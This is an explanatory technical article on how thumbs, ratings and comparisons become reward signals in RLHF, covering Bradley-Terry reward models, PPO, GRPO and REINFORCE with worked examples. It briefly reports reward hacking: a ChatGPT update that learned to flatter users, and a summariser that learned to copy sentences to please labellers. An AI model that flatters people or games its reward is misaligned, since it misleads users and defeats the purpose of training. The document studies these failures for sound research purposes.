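# Thumbs, ratings and comparisons as reward signals in reinforcement learning from human feedback

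## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which most people can recognise in an answer but nobody can write down as a formula. Reinforcement learning in general, which is older than RLHF, adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a number called the reward. In a video game, the reward might be the score. A chatbot has no score, so its developers estimate a reward from people's opinions of its responses. People can express those opinions as a thumbs up or down, a rating out of five, or a choice between two responses, and each form provides different information.

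The method became standard after OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that their human judges preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Their pipeline is still the usual template. It starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating answers people wrote. The next four steps are to sample responses, collect judgements of them, fit a reward model to the judgements, and train the language model on the reward model's scores.

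### One prompt, two responses, four kinds of judgement

The language model in training is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Sampling from it twice usually produces two different responses. Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A recommends ten minutes in boiling water, then a bowl of cold water to stop the cooking. Response B gives the same advice after a paragraph on how eggs vary in size. Both are correct, but a reader in a hurry would prefer A.

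Next, a person reads the responses. The table shows how one reader might judge this invented pair in each common form of feedback.

| Form | What the person does | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Puts one of two labels on a single response | A: thumbs up; B: thumbs up |
| Rating | Scores a single response on a fixed scale, here 1 to 5 | A: 5; B: 4 |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two responses to the same prompt | A is better |
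| Graded comparison | Picks the better one and says how much better it is | A is slightly better |

The thumbs show that both responses were acceptable, but not that the reader preferred A. This is a general weakness of this form of feedback. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the method, points out that responses of similar quality are hard to tell apart when people judge each one alone. The problem is usually worse in a working chatbot than in the table, because a user sees only one response and may or may not rate it. The thumbs on A and B would then come from different people, and most thumbs concern different prompts. These judgements are called unpaired data because they have no second response to compare.

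A rating preserves the preference here and also shows roughly how good each response is. But one person's 4 can be another's 3, and a reader who gives two responses a 4 may still prefer one of them.

In a comparison, the reader only has to decide which response is better, not what a 4 means, and can separate two responses that are very close in quality. But a comparison doesn't show whether either response is good. If both responses had recommended boiling the egg for an hour, the shorter one might still have won. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is better than the alternatives shown, but all of them may be wrong.

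A graded comparison records how much better one response is than the other. It distinguishes "slightly better" from "much better", which a plain comparison would record as the same win. But "slightly" has no fixed size, and a graded comparison, like a plain one, doesn't show how good the responses are overall.

Ordinal information gives only the order of a set of responses, while cardinal information also gives the size of the differences between them. Three responses with true qualities of 9, 8 and 2 have the same order as three with qualities of 9, 3 and 2, even though the middle response is nearly as good as the best in the first set and nearly as bad as the worst in the second. A comparison is ordinal, and a rating is cardinal only to the extent that people space the steps evenly, so that going from 1 to 2 means as much improvement as going from 4 to 5.

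### Fitting a reward model and training on it

Training a policy takes far more responses than people could judge, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which replaces human judgement during reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

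How does "A is better" become a number? The usual route goes through the logistic function, written σ, which converts any number x into a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function gives 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.73 at x = 1 and about 0.95 at x = 3. Its values at x and −x add up to 1, so x = −1 gives about 0.27. Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with a probability of about 73%. This link between reward differences and choices is an assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Training then adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the choices people made.

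In this kind of reward model, the reward for response A minus the reward for response B is the log-odds that a person will choose A over B. If the probability of choosing A is 0.73, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's reward is about 1 higher than B's.

Other forms of feedback need other conversions. A model of thumbs can pass a single response's score through the logistic function, so that a score of 2.2 becomes a 90% chance of a thumbs up. A model of ratings can learn to predict the rating directly, returning a score close to 5 for A and 4 for B. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe every kind of feedback as a measurement that an interface takes from a person and that the developer has to translate into a form that can update a reward model. The choice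 of translation determines what the resulting number means.

In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of responses with above-expected reward in small, clipped steps. After enough updates, the policy will tend to give answers like A, without the paragraph on the sizes of eggs. Developers can then collect new judgements on the improved policy's responses and repeat the process. Lambert considers data from the current family of models particularly important, because response patterns differ between models and a reward model scores familiar patterns more reliably.

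### From scores to comparisons to rankings

Early systems used scores, which seems the obvious choice when the algorithm needs a number. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person taught a program to play Tetris by watching it place the pieces and signalling approval or disapproval, for instance with a button. The program fitted a linear model to the trainer's signals and played whichever move the model predicted would earn the most approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared five at most. Some of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after several thousand games.

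Knox and Stone also found two problems that today's thumbs share. Trainers became stricter as the program improved, so the same signal meant different things early and late in training. Knox and Stone concluded that the learning method must give recent feedback more weight. Silence was also ambiguous, because a trainer who sent nothing might have been neutral about a move or might have left the program to play by itself. The algorithm therefore skipped those moves instead of treating them as zeros.

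The turn to comparisons came with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, which need far more practice than a person could supervise move by move. They showed people two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. With 700 such answers, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, by giving 900 answers themselves in under an hour.

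In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because they had found while collecting labels that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. In a separate experiment, they replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted one reward model to the program's comparisons and another to its exact scores. On the robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, even though the scores contained no human error. The researchers attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so widely that predicting their size was harder than predicting which clip would win. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The experiment therefore tested whether reward models learn better from comparisons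 than from scores, but not whether people give comparisons more consistently.

Researchers working on language models adopted comparisons from earlier work. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) report in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the earliest such project, in 2019, had people choose from batches of four responses, and that a project on summarising text then switched to pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to collect comparisons faster, asked them to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, though the contractor reads each response only about once. Even with training and detailed instructions, these contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

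OpenAI's contractors also rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. OpenAI used these answers to evaluate its models and trained the reward model only on the comparisons. This practice became so common that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people now treat RLHF as another name for learning from preferences.

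### Who supplies the judgements now

According to Lambert, professional annotators produce the preference data for the most popular language models as of 2026. Data companies employ them and deliver the results in weekly batches. A contract might run for six weeks, and one worth around $500,000 is considered small. The most common task is a graded comparison, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which left no midpoint for a tie. Developers often discard the grades before training and keep only which response won. Ratings are now used mostly as extra information attached to a comparison. Many teams replace part of the human data with judgements from other AI models, but the leading companies don't publish the proportions.

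Users of deployed systems give their judgements mostly as thumbs, but some are also asked for comparisons. ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two responses and asked which they prefer, and image generators such as Midjourney routinely offer several pictures to choose from. *RLHF Deciphered* therefore goes too far in treating comparisons as practical for paid labellers but not for real users. Comparisons do take more effort, though, because the user has to read a second answer instead of just tapping once. Some applications train on this feedback, and others use it only to decide which of two models is better.

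In 2025, two companies described using user reactions as part of the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one of Meta's reward models on the heart emoji, which users attached to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing signals. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

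Both companies were adding numbers that came from different kinds of judgement. For the egg, a developer might have a thumbs model that gives response A 0.90, a ratings model that gives it 5 and a comparison model that gives it 1.5. PPO can use any of these scores, or their sum, as the reward. But the 0.90 is a probability, the 5 is a position on a scale that someone chose, and the 1.5 is meaningful only relative to response B's 0.5. Which of these judgements can serve as a reward, and what goes wrong when a developer mixes them?

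## What PPO needs from a reward signal

Although PPO accepts any number as a reward, a useful reward has to meet five requirements.

1. It scores a single response. PPO needs a number for each response the policy samples, even if people judged the responses in pairs.
2. It orders responses to the same prompt correctly.
3. It gives differences a consistent size. Among responses to one prompt, a difference of 2 should mean twice as much improvement as a difference of 1.
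4. It keeps that size comparable across prompts. A difference of 2 between two egg recipes should matter as much as a difference of 2 between two answers about the dose of a medicine.
5. It holds up under optimisation. High scores should still go to good responses after training has pushed the policy towards whatever scores highly.

A developer can't fully check the last requirement before training. Lambert and Calandra (2023) point out in *The Alignment Ceiling* that engineers commonly take a rising reward as proof that the model is improving, although nobody has shown that the two go together. Reward models typically agree with at most 60% to 75% of the human choices held back for testing, and PPO can exploit their errors. OpenAI met this problem early, in the 2019 project that asked people to choose from four responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon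 and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model trained to summarise articles learned to copy whole sentences. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

### From a reward to an update

Suppose the egg prompt has only two possible responses. The starting model gives the short response A a probability of 20% and the longer response B 80%. Their rewards are again 1.5 and 0.5, and training has already raised A's probability to 30%.

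After sampling a response and scoring it, PPO subtracts the KL penalty:

R = r − β · log(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the policy's current probability for the response, p₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the penalty for response A is log(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41, so its reward falls from 1.5 to 1.09. Response B has become less likely than at the start, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises from 0.5 to 0.63. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also kept the text coherent, which they had not asked the labellers to judge.

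Next, PPO compares the reward of 1.09 with a prediction of what the policy earns on average for this prompt. A second network, the critic or value model, makes this prediction. A perfect critic would predict 0.77 here, since the policy gives A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time. The advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction, about +0.32 for A and −0.14 for B, so PPO makes A more likely and B less likely.

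The last step limits the size of the change. Let q be the new probability of a response divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

min( q · advantage, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage )

where the clip function replaces any q outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2, raising A's probability from 30% to 36% brings all the available gain, and going further brings none until the policy has sampled new responses. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original PPO paper, explains, taking the smaller of the two values makes the estimate pessimistic. The clip removes the gain from a large move in the right direction but leaves the full loss from a move in the wrong one.

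A real response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and PPO does this calculation for each token. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every token has its own KL penalty and the reward model's score is added only at the last token. The critic has to predict how the finished response will turn out from each unfinished version.

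### The policy that maximises the objective

What would the policy look like if training could run to perfection? For one prompt, the objective is the average penalised reward:

J = Σ p(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. Because r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the two terms in the brackets combine into one:

J = −β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / ( p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

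The weights p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a set of probabilities:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting p* into the objective gives

J = β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p*(y) )

The policy does not affect the first term. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. J is therefore highest when the policy equals p*. This ideal policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

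In the egg example, with β at 1, A's weight is 0.2 × e^1.5, or 0.90, and B's is 0.8 × e^0.5, or 1.32. A's share is 0.90 out of 2.22, about 40%. The table shows how that share changes with the reward and β.

| Change | Reward of A | Reward of B | β | Ideal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Add 10 to both rewards | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Double both rewards | 3 | 1 | 1 | 65% |
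| Halve β | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% |

Adding 10 to every reward multiplies every weight by e^(10/β), and Z by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The same holds for any offset that depends only on the prompt, even if each prompt has a different one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states as a lemma that two rewards that differ only by such an offset have the same ideal policy. This is convenient for reward models trained on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards and leaves each prompt's offset undetermined.

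Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because both turn e^(r/β) into e^(cr/β). Doubling both the reward and β therefore changes nothing. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes used a controller that corrected for scale automatically. It raised β by up to 2% per adjustment when the policy had moved further from the starting model than a chosen target, and lowered β when the policy had moved less.

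However, PPO uses the same β for every prompt, so changing β cannot correct a reward scale that varies between prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on cooking prompts as on medical ones for no good reason, the policy will change as if β were half as large on the cooking prompts.

The reward also needs to reflect how much responses differ in quality, not just their order. The earlier sets of three responses, with qualities of 9, 8 and 2 and of 9, 3 and 2, have the same order. But if the starting model gives all three responses in each set equal probability and β is 1, the ideal policy gives the middle response a probability of 27% in the first set and about 0.2% in the second.

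Developers often choose a much smaller β. OpenAI used 0.02 in most runs for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). At that value, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^50. The ideal policy would then almost always give the highest-scoring response, even if its score came from the reward model's mistakes. Real runs normally stop long before reaching that policy, so the formula describes only the direction of training.

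### Normalisation, reward clipping and the critic

An offset in the reward can change the result of training even though it doesn't change the ideal policy. The effect depends largely on how developers process the reward before PPO uses it.

Some normalisation is harmless. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's responses. They used the same shift and scale factor for every prompt, which amounts to choosing a different β. For the book summaries, OpenAI shifted the reward so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The researchers said the main benefit was that runs were slightly easier to compare, and they were unsure whether it helped training.

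Normalising each batch separately is riskier. Suppose a batch contains the egg prompt and a prompt about rice, each with one response at 1.5 and one at 0.5. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.5, so dividing by it turns each difference of 1 into 2. Now suppose the rice prompt has an offset of −5, which makes its rewards −3.5 and −4.5. The offset changes neither the preferences nor the ideal policy, but it raises the standard deviation to about 2.5. The differences for both prompts then shrink to about 0.4 after normalisation, a fifth of what they were without the offset. The scaling factor also changes from batch to batch, so the effective β depends on which prompts share a batch.

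Reward clipping, unlike PPO's clipping of the probability ratio, replaces any reward beyond a lower or upper limit with that limit. With limits of −5 and 5, the egg rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 pass through unchanged. If 10 were added to both, they would both be clipped to 5, and the preference would be lost. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison-trained reward model at Nvidia whose scores on a standard benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Limits of ±5 would have given it the same reward as every other response that scored below −5.

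A smooth limit on the reward loses less information than a hard cutoff. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) proposes rewarding a response with its probability of beating a reference answer to the same prompt. The comparison removes the prompt's offset, and the reward can't exceed 1. Once a response is almost certain to win, further improvement adds very little reward, which should reduce reward hacking, according to the paper. However, equal improvements no longer raise the reward by equal amounts. On the logistic curve, increasing the lead over the reference from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 0.23, while increasing it from 3 to 4 raises the reward by only 0.03.

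The critic can also cause trouble, though less visibly, because it has to learn every offset. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that two rewards with identical preference information can produce different PPO updates if the critic starts from the same point. If the critic predicts 1 for the egg prompt and an offset then raises both rewards by 10, their advantages rise to about 10, and PPO tries to raise the probability of whichever response it sampled. These pushes would cancel out over very many samples, but a batch contains few responses to each prompt, so they add noise. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about the term that normalises the reward for each prompt. It doesn't affect the ideal policy, but leaving it out can make training unstable, and a critic that learns it can be hard to train.

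OpenAI initialized the critic for its book-summarization model from the reward model's weights, which gave the critic a first estimate of each prompt's reward level. Developers can also subtract the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt. If the policy samples several responses to each prompt, their average reward can replace the critic, and any offset the rewards share cancels exactly.

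Subtracting a prompt's average score discards information about how good its responses are compared with responses to other prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to pick the best 30% of about 1,500 responses to many different prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt and picked again. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the subtracted averages had partly reflected this. So although PPO only needs score differences within each prompt to be comparable across prompts, a developer who filters training data across prompts needs the scores themselves to be comparable.

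### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO, has no critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and computes the advantage as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean of a prompt's rewards removes the prompt's offset. Dividing by their standard deviation also removes its scale, so a minor fault on one prompt can be penalized as much as a serious fault on another.

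Suppose two egg recipes score 1.5 and 1.4 because the second has a clumsy sentence, and two answers about a medicine score 3 and −5 because the second recommends a dangerous dose. GRPO subtracts each pair's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is 0.05 for the recipes and 4 for the medicine answers. The advantages in both pairs are then +1 and −1, so GRPO pushes equally hard against the clumsy sentence and the dangerous dose. Since GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, dividing the reward by a number works like multiplying β by that number. The effective β is therefore 80 times as large for the medicine answers as for the recipes.

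The division could help if a reward model spread its scores more widely on some prompts by accident. But it also enlarges very small differences, which are the most likely to be errors in the reward model's scores.

Researchers have studied division by the standard deviation mostly on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of eight answers with one right, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division makes the advantages about three times as large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, concludes that the formula concentrates on problems where almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong, and nearly ignores evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive a milder effect. A problem's total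 weight in training is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it, so an even split still counts most. A group of eight with one right answer has 66% of the weight of an even split under GRPO, and would have 44% without the division. On a collection of about 216,000 problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of training spent on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

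That shift may not matter much for the final model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test on a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy on school mathematics. A version without the division, which also changed how the loss depends on response length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The average gain was smaller than the difference between those two runs. A test with right-or-wrong rewards also can't show the problem with the egg and the medicine, because those rewards treat every wrong answer as equally bad.

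### PPO against REINFORCE

REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than PPO, can work without a critic and still preserve the scale of the reward. It adjusts the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage. In the leave-one-out version, the advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. This subtraction cancels any constant added to all the rewards for that prompt, but a serious fault still counts for more than a trivial one.

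In 2024, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and with REINFORCE, using the same prompts and the reward model whose scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a GPT-4 model judges each answer against one from an older GPT-4. The starting model scored 55.7, the PPO model 58.6 and the REINFORCE model 85.0. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length, the PPO model scored 43.8 and the REINFORCE model 57.6.

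Wang and colleagues suggested that the critic caused PPO's worse result, because a learned critic can introduce bias and instability, while the average reward of other responses is an unbiased estimate. They didn't test this explanation, and the runs differed in other ways. REINFORCE sampled four times as many responses per step as PPO, and its chosen model came from step 95, while the PPO model came from two shorter rounds stopped at steps 26 and 40. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, since the team searched more settings for PPO than for REINFORCE and started PPO's critic from the reward model. The result is good evidence that REINFORCE was the better choice for this reward model and budget, but it doesn't show how much of the 26-point gap came from the critic.

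Wu and colleagues had found a smaller advantage in 2023. Their critic-free method samples two responses to a prompt and trains on the difference between their rewards. GPT-4 chose its answers over PPO's in 57% of cases on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The method also updates whole responses instead of single tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect either.

Critic-free methods have since become common, partly because they use less memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a copy of the starting model. But *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that PPO and even plain REINFORCE also work unexpectedly well on language models, and argues that GRPO's way of computing the advantage can't be the only reason for the gains.

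*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026) suggests a different weakness in the critic. It reports that PPO's critics retain the differences between whole responses but fail to track how the expected reward changes within a single response. A critic that can tell good responses from bad ones can probably learn a prompt's offset too, so offsets may not be its main problem. A critic is supposed to improve on critic-free methods, which derive their advantages from complete responses, by judging each token separately. If it can't do that, PPO requires an extra model for little benefit.

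## Pairwise comparisons and rankings

The rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 in the egg example are the kind of scores that a reward model learns from comparisons. They rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than RLHF. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, whose idea Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Every item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength:

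P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the strength. Response A has a strength of e^1.5, or 4.48, and response B has a strength of e^0.5, or 1.65, so A wins with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), the same 73% as before. Dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength gives the logistic function of A's reward minus B's.

### The loss for one pair

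Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), for each comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

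loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Lambert treats this as the standard way to train a reward model. It is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the two rewards depends only on the margin d, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Increasing the chosen reward lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(d), and increasing the rejected reward raises it at the same rate. This rate is the probability the model gave to the person preferring the rejected response.

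| Margin d | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.049 | 0.95 |

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. When a reader chooses A, training pushes A's reward up and B's down with a force of 0.27 each. When a reader chooses B, training pushes both rewards the other way with a force of 0.73 each. If 73 out of 100 readers choose A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), and the margin stays at 1.

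### From rankings to pairs

A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each of InstructGPT's rankings of nine gave 36. OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, or eight in a ranking of nine, so one pass trained the model on the same response up to eight times.

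The researchers solved this by keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch and averaging their losses. The model scored each of the nine responses once, and those scores were enough to calculate the differences for all 36 pairs. This took much less computation, and accuracy on new comparisons improved. Averaging also kept a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

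The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this problem by treating the ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with a probability proportional to e^reward. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, A comes first with a probability of 67% and B then beats C with a probability of 73%, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. Three independent comparisons would produce that ranking 47% of the time. They would also produce a loop 13% of the time, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible in a ranking.

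*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed two ways to estimate rewards from rankings, splitting each ranking into pairs and treating it whole, for rewards that are a linear function of known features. Both converge on the true rewards, but treating the ranking whole gives estimates with less random error.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the set. This is a weakness when the set contains near-copies, which sampling from one policy can easily produce. For example, if B has a 27% chance of ranking above A, adding an exact copy of A lowers B's chance of coming first to 16% under the model. But a reader who prefers B to A would also prefer it to the copy, so B's chance should stay at 27%.

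### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not their level. In a chess tournament where every player is linked to every other through a chain of opponents, the same constant can be added to every player's score without changing the differences. Statisticians usually fix this constant by making the scores add up to zero. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt have their own undetermined constant.

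These offsets do little harm in PPO, but they make the score of a single response hard to interpret. Given Nvidia's range of −33.5 to 2.65, Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry scores are useful for picking the best of several responses to a prompt, but not for filtering a dataset by a fixed threshold.

The loss does not determine the offset, but a trained network still produces some value for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether supervising that value helps. They trained small reward models on the same preference pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and others to match both the rating difference within each pair and the pair's average rating. When the models picked the best 30% of responses across many prompts, the picks of the models trained to match average ratings as well were 0.18 points better on a scale from 0 to 4.

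Free offsets also cause trouble when a developer combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains that if the models settle on different offsets for a prompt, taking their minimum or median score is meaningless. If one model gives the egg responses 1.5 and 0.5 and another gives them 11 and 10, the minimum always comes from the first model. The remedy is to add a small penalty to the loss:

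η · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

Here η is a small positive number. For the egg pair, the penalty pulls the rewards from 1.5 and 0.5 towards 0.5 and −0.5. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning. However, the penalty sets the level only by convention, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of dangerous ones would both have rewards centred on zero.

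### Margins without a limit

The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. When people disagree about a pair, their conflicting labels keep the best-fitting margin finite. With one label per pair, a larger margin always fits better. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that a finite best fit exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Two responses compared only once fail this condition because one of them has no wins.

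*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how too few comparisons can mislead a policy. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one with the third. The first option's estimated margin over the second is close to 1. Its estimated margin over the third goes to plus infinity if it wins their one comparison (a 73% chance) and to minus infinity if it loses. So there is a 27% chance that the policy will settle on the third option.

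A real reward model scores all responses with the same weights, so labels on similar responses limit the margin between the two scores in a pair. But a large network can memorise its training pairs and inflate the margins anyway. OpenAI and Nvidia both stopped training their reward models after one pass through the comparisons because further passes caused overfitting. In PPO, an inflated margin on a prompt has a similar effect to weakening the KL penalty for that prompt.

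Developers can also penalise large rewards or soften the labels. If the target probability of choosing A is 90% instead of 100%, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. Iterative data smoothing softens labels by moving them towards the model's predictions after each pass. In theory, the model learns the right probabilities for pairs with many comparisons, and pairs with few have little effect on it.

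### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, but a reader may have no preference between two nearly identical egg recipes. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to give such responses the same rank, then dropped the tied pairs from training. Nvidia didn't let annotators call two responses equally good, because it wanted them to look harder for differences. It told them to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal, so some of the recorded preferences reflect only this rule. Several annotators judged each pair, and Nvidia also dropped the 22% of pairs for which their judgements averaged out to no preference.

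Dropping ties is simple, but it discards evidence that two responses deserve similar rewards. A developer can keep that evidence by setting the target probability for a tied pair to 50%, which makes the loss lowest when the rewards are equal. Another option is the Rao-Kupper model, which adds a tie as a third outcome. In this model, a response wins only if it is ahead by more than a learned threshold. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and the threshold is 0.5, the probability that A wins is σ(1 − 0.5), or 62%, and the probability that B wins is σ(−1 − 0.5), or 18%, which leaves a 20% chance of a tie.

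### Circular preferences

Giving each response one reward puts the responses in a single order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then under the model A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Three readers can together break this rule even if each is consistent. Suppose one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with the same probabilities.

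One person's preferences can also form a loop if a different quality decides each comparison. A reader might choose A over B because it is shorter, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is more thorough. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed hundreds of such loops from an existing dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

There is a simple test for whether any set of rewards fits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each pair's log-odds are a difference between two rewards, so around a loop they must cancel:

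(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

For the three readers, each pair has odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of 0.69, and the three log-odds add up to 2.08. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

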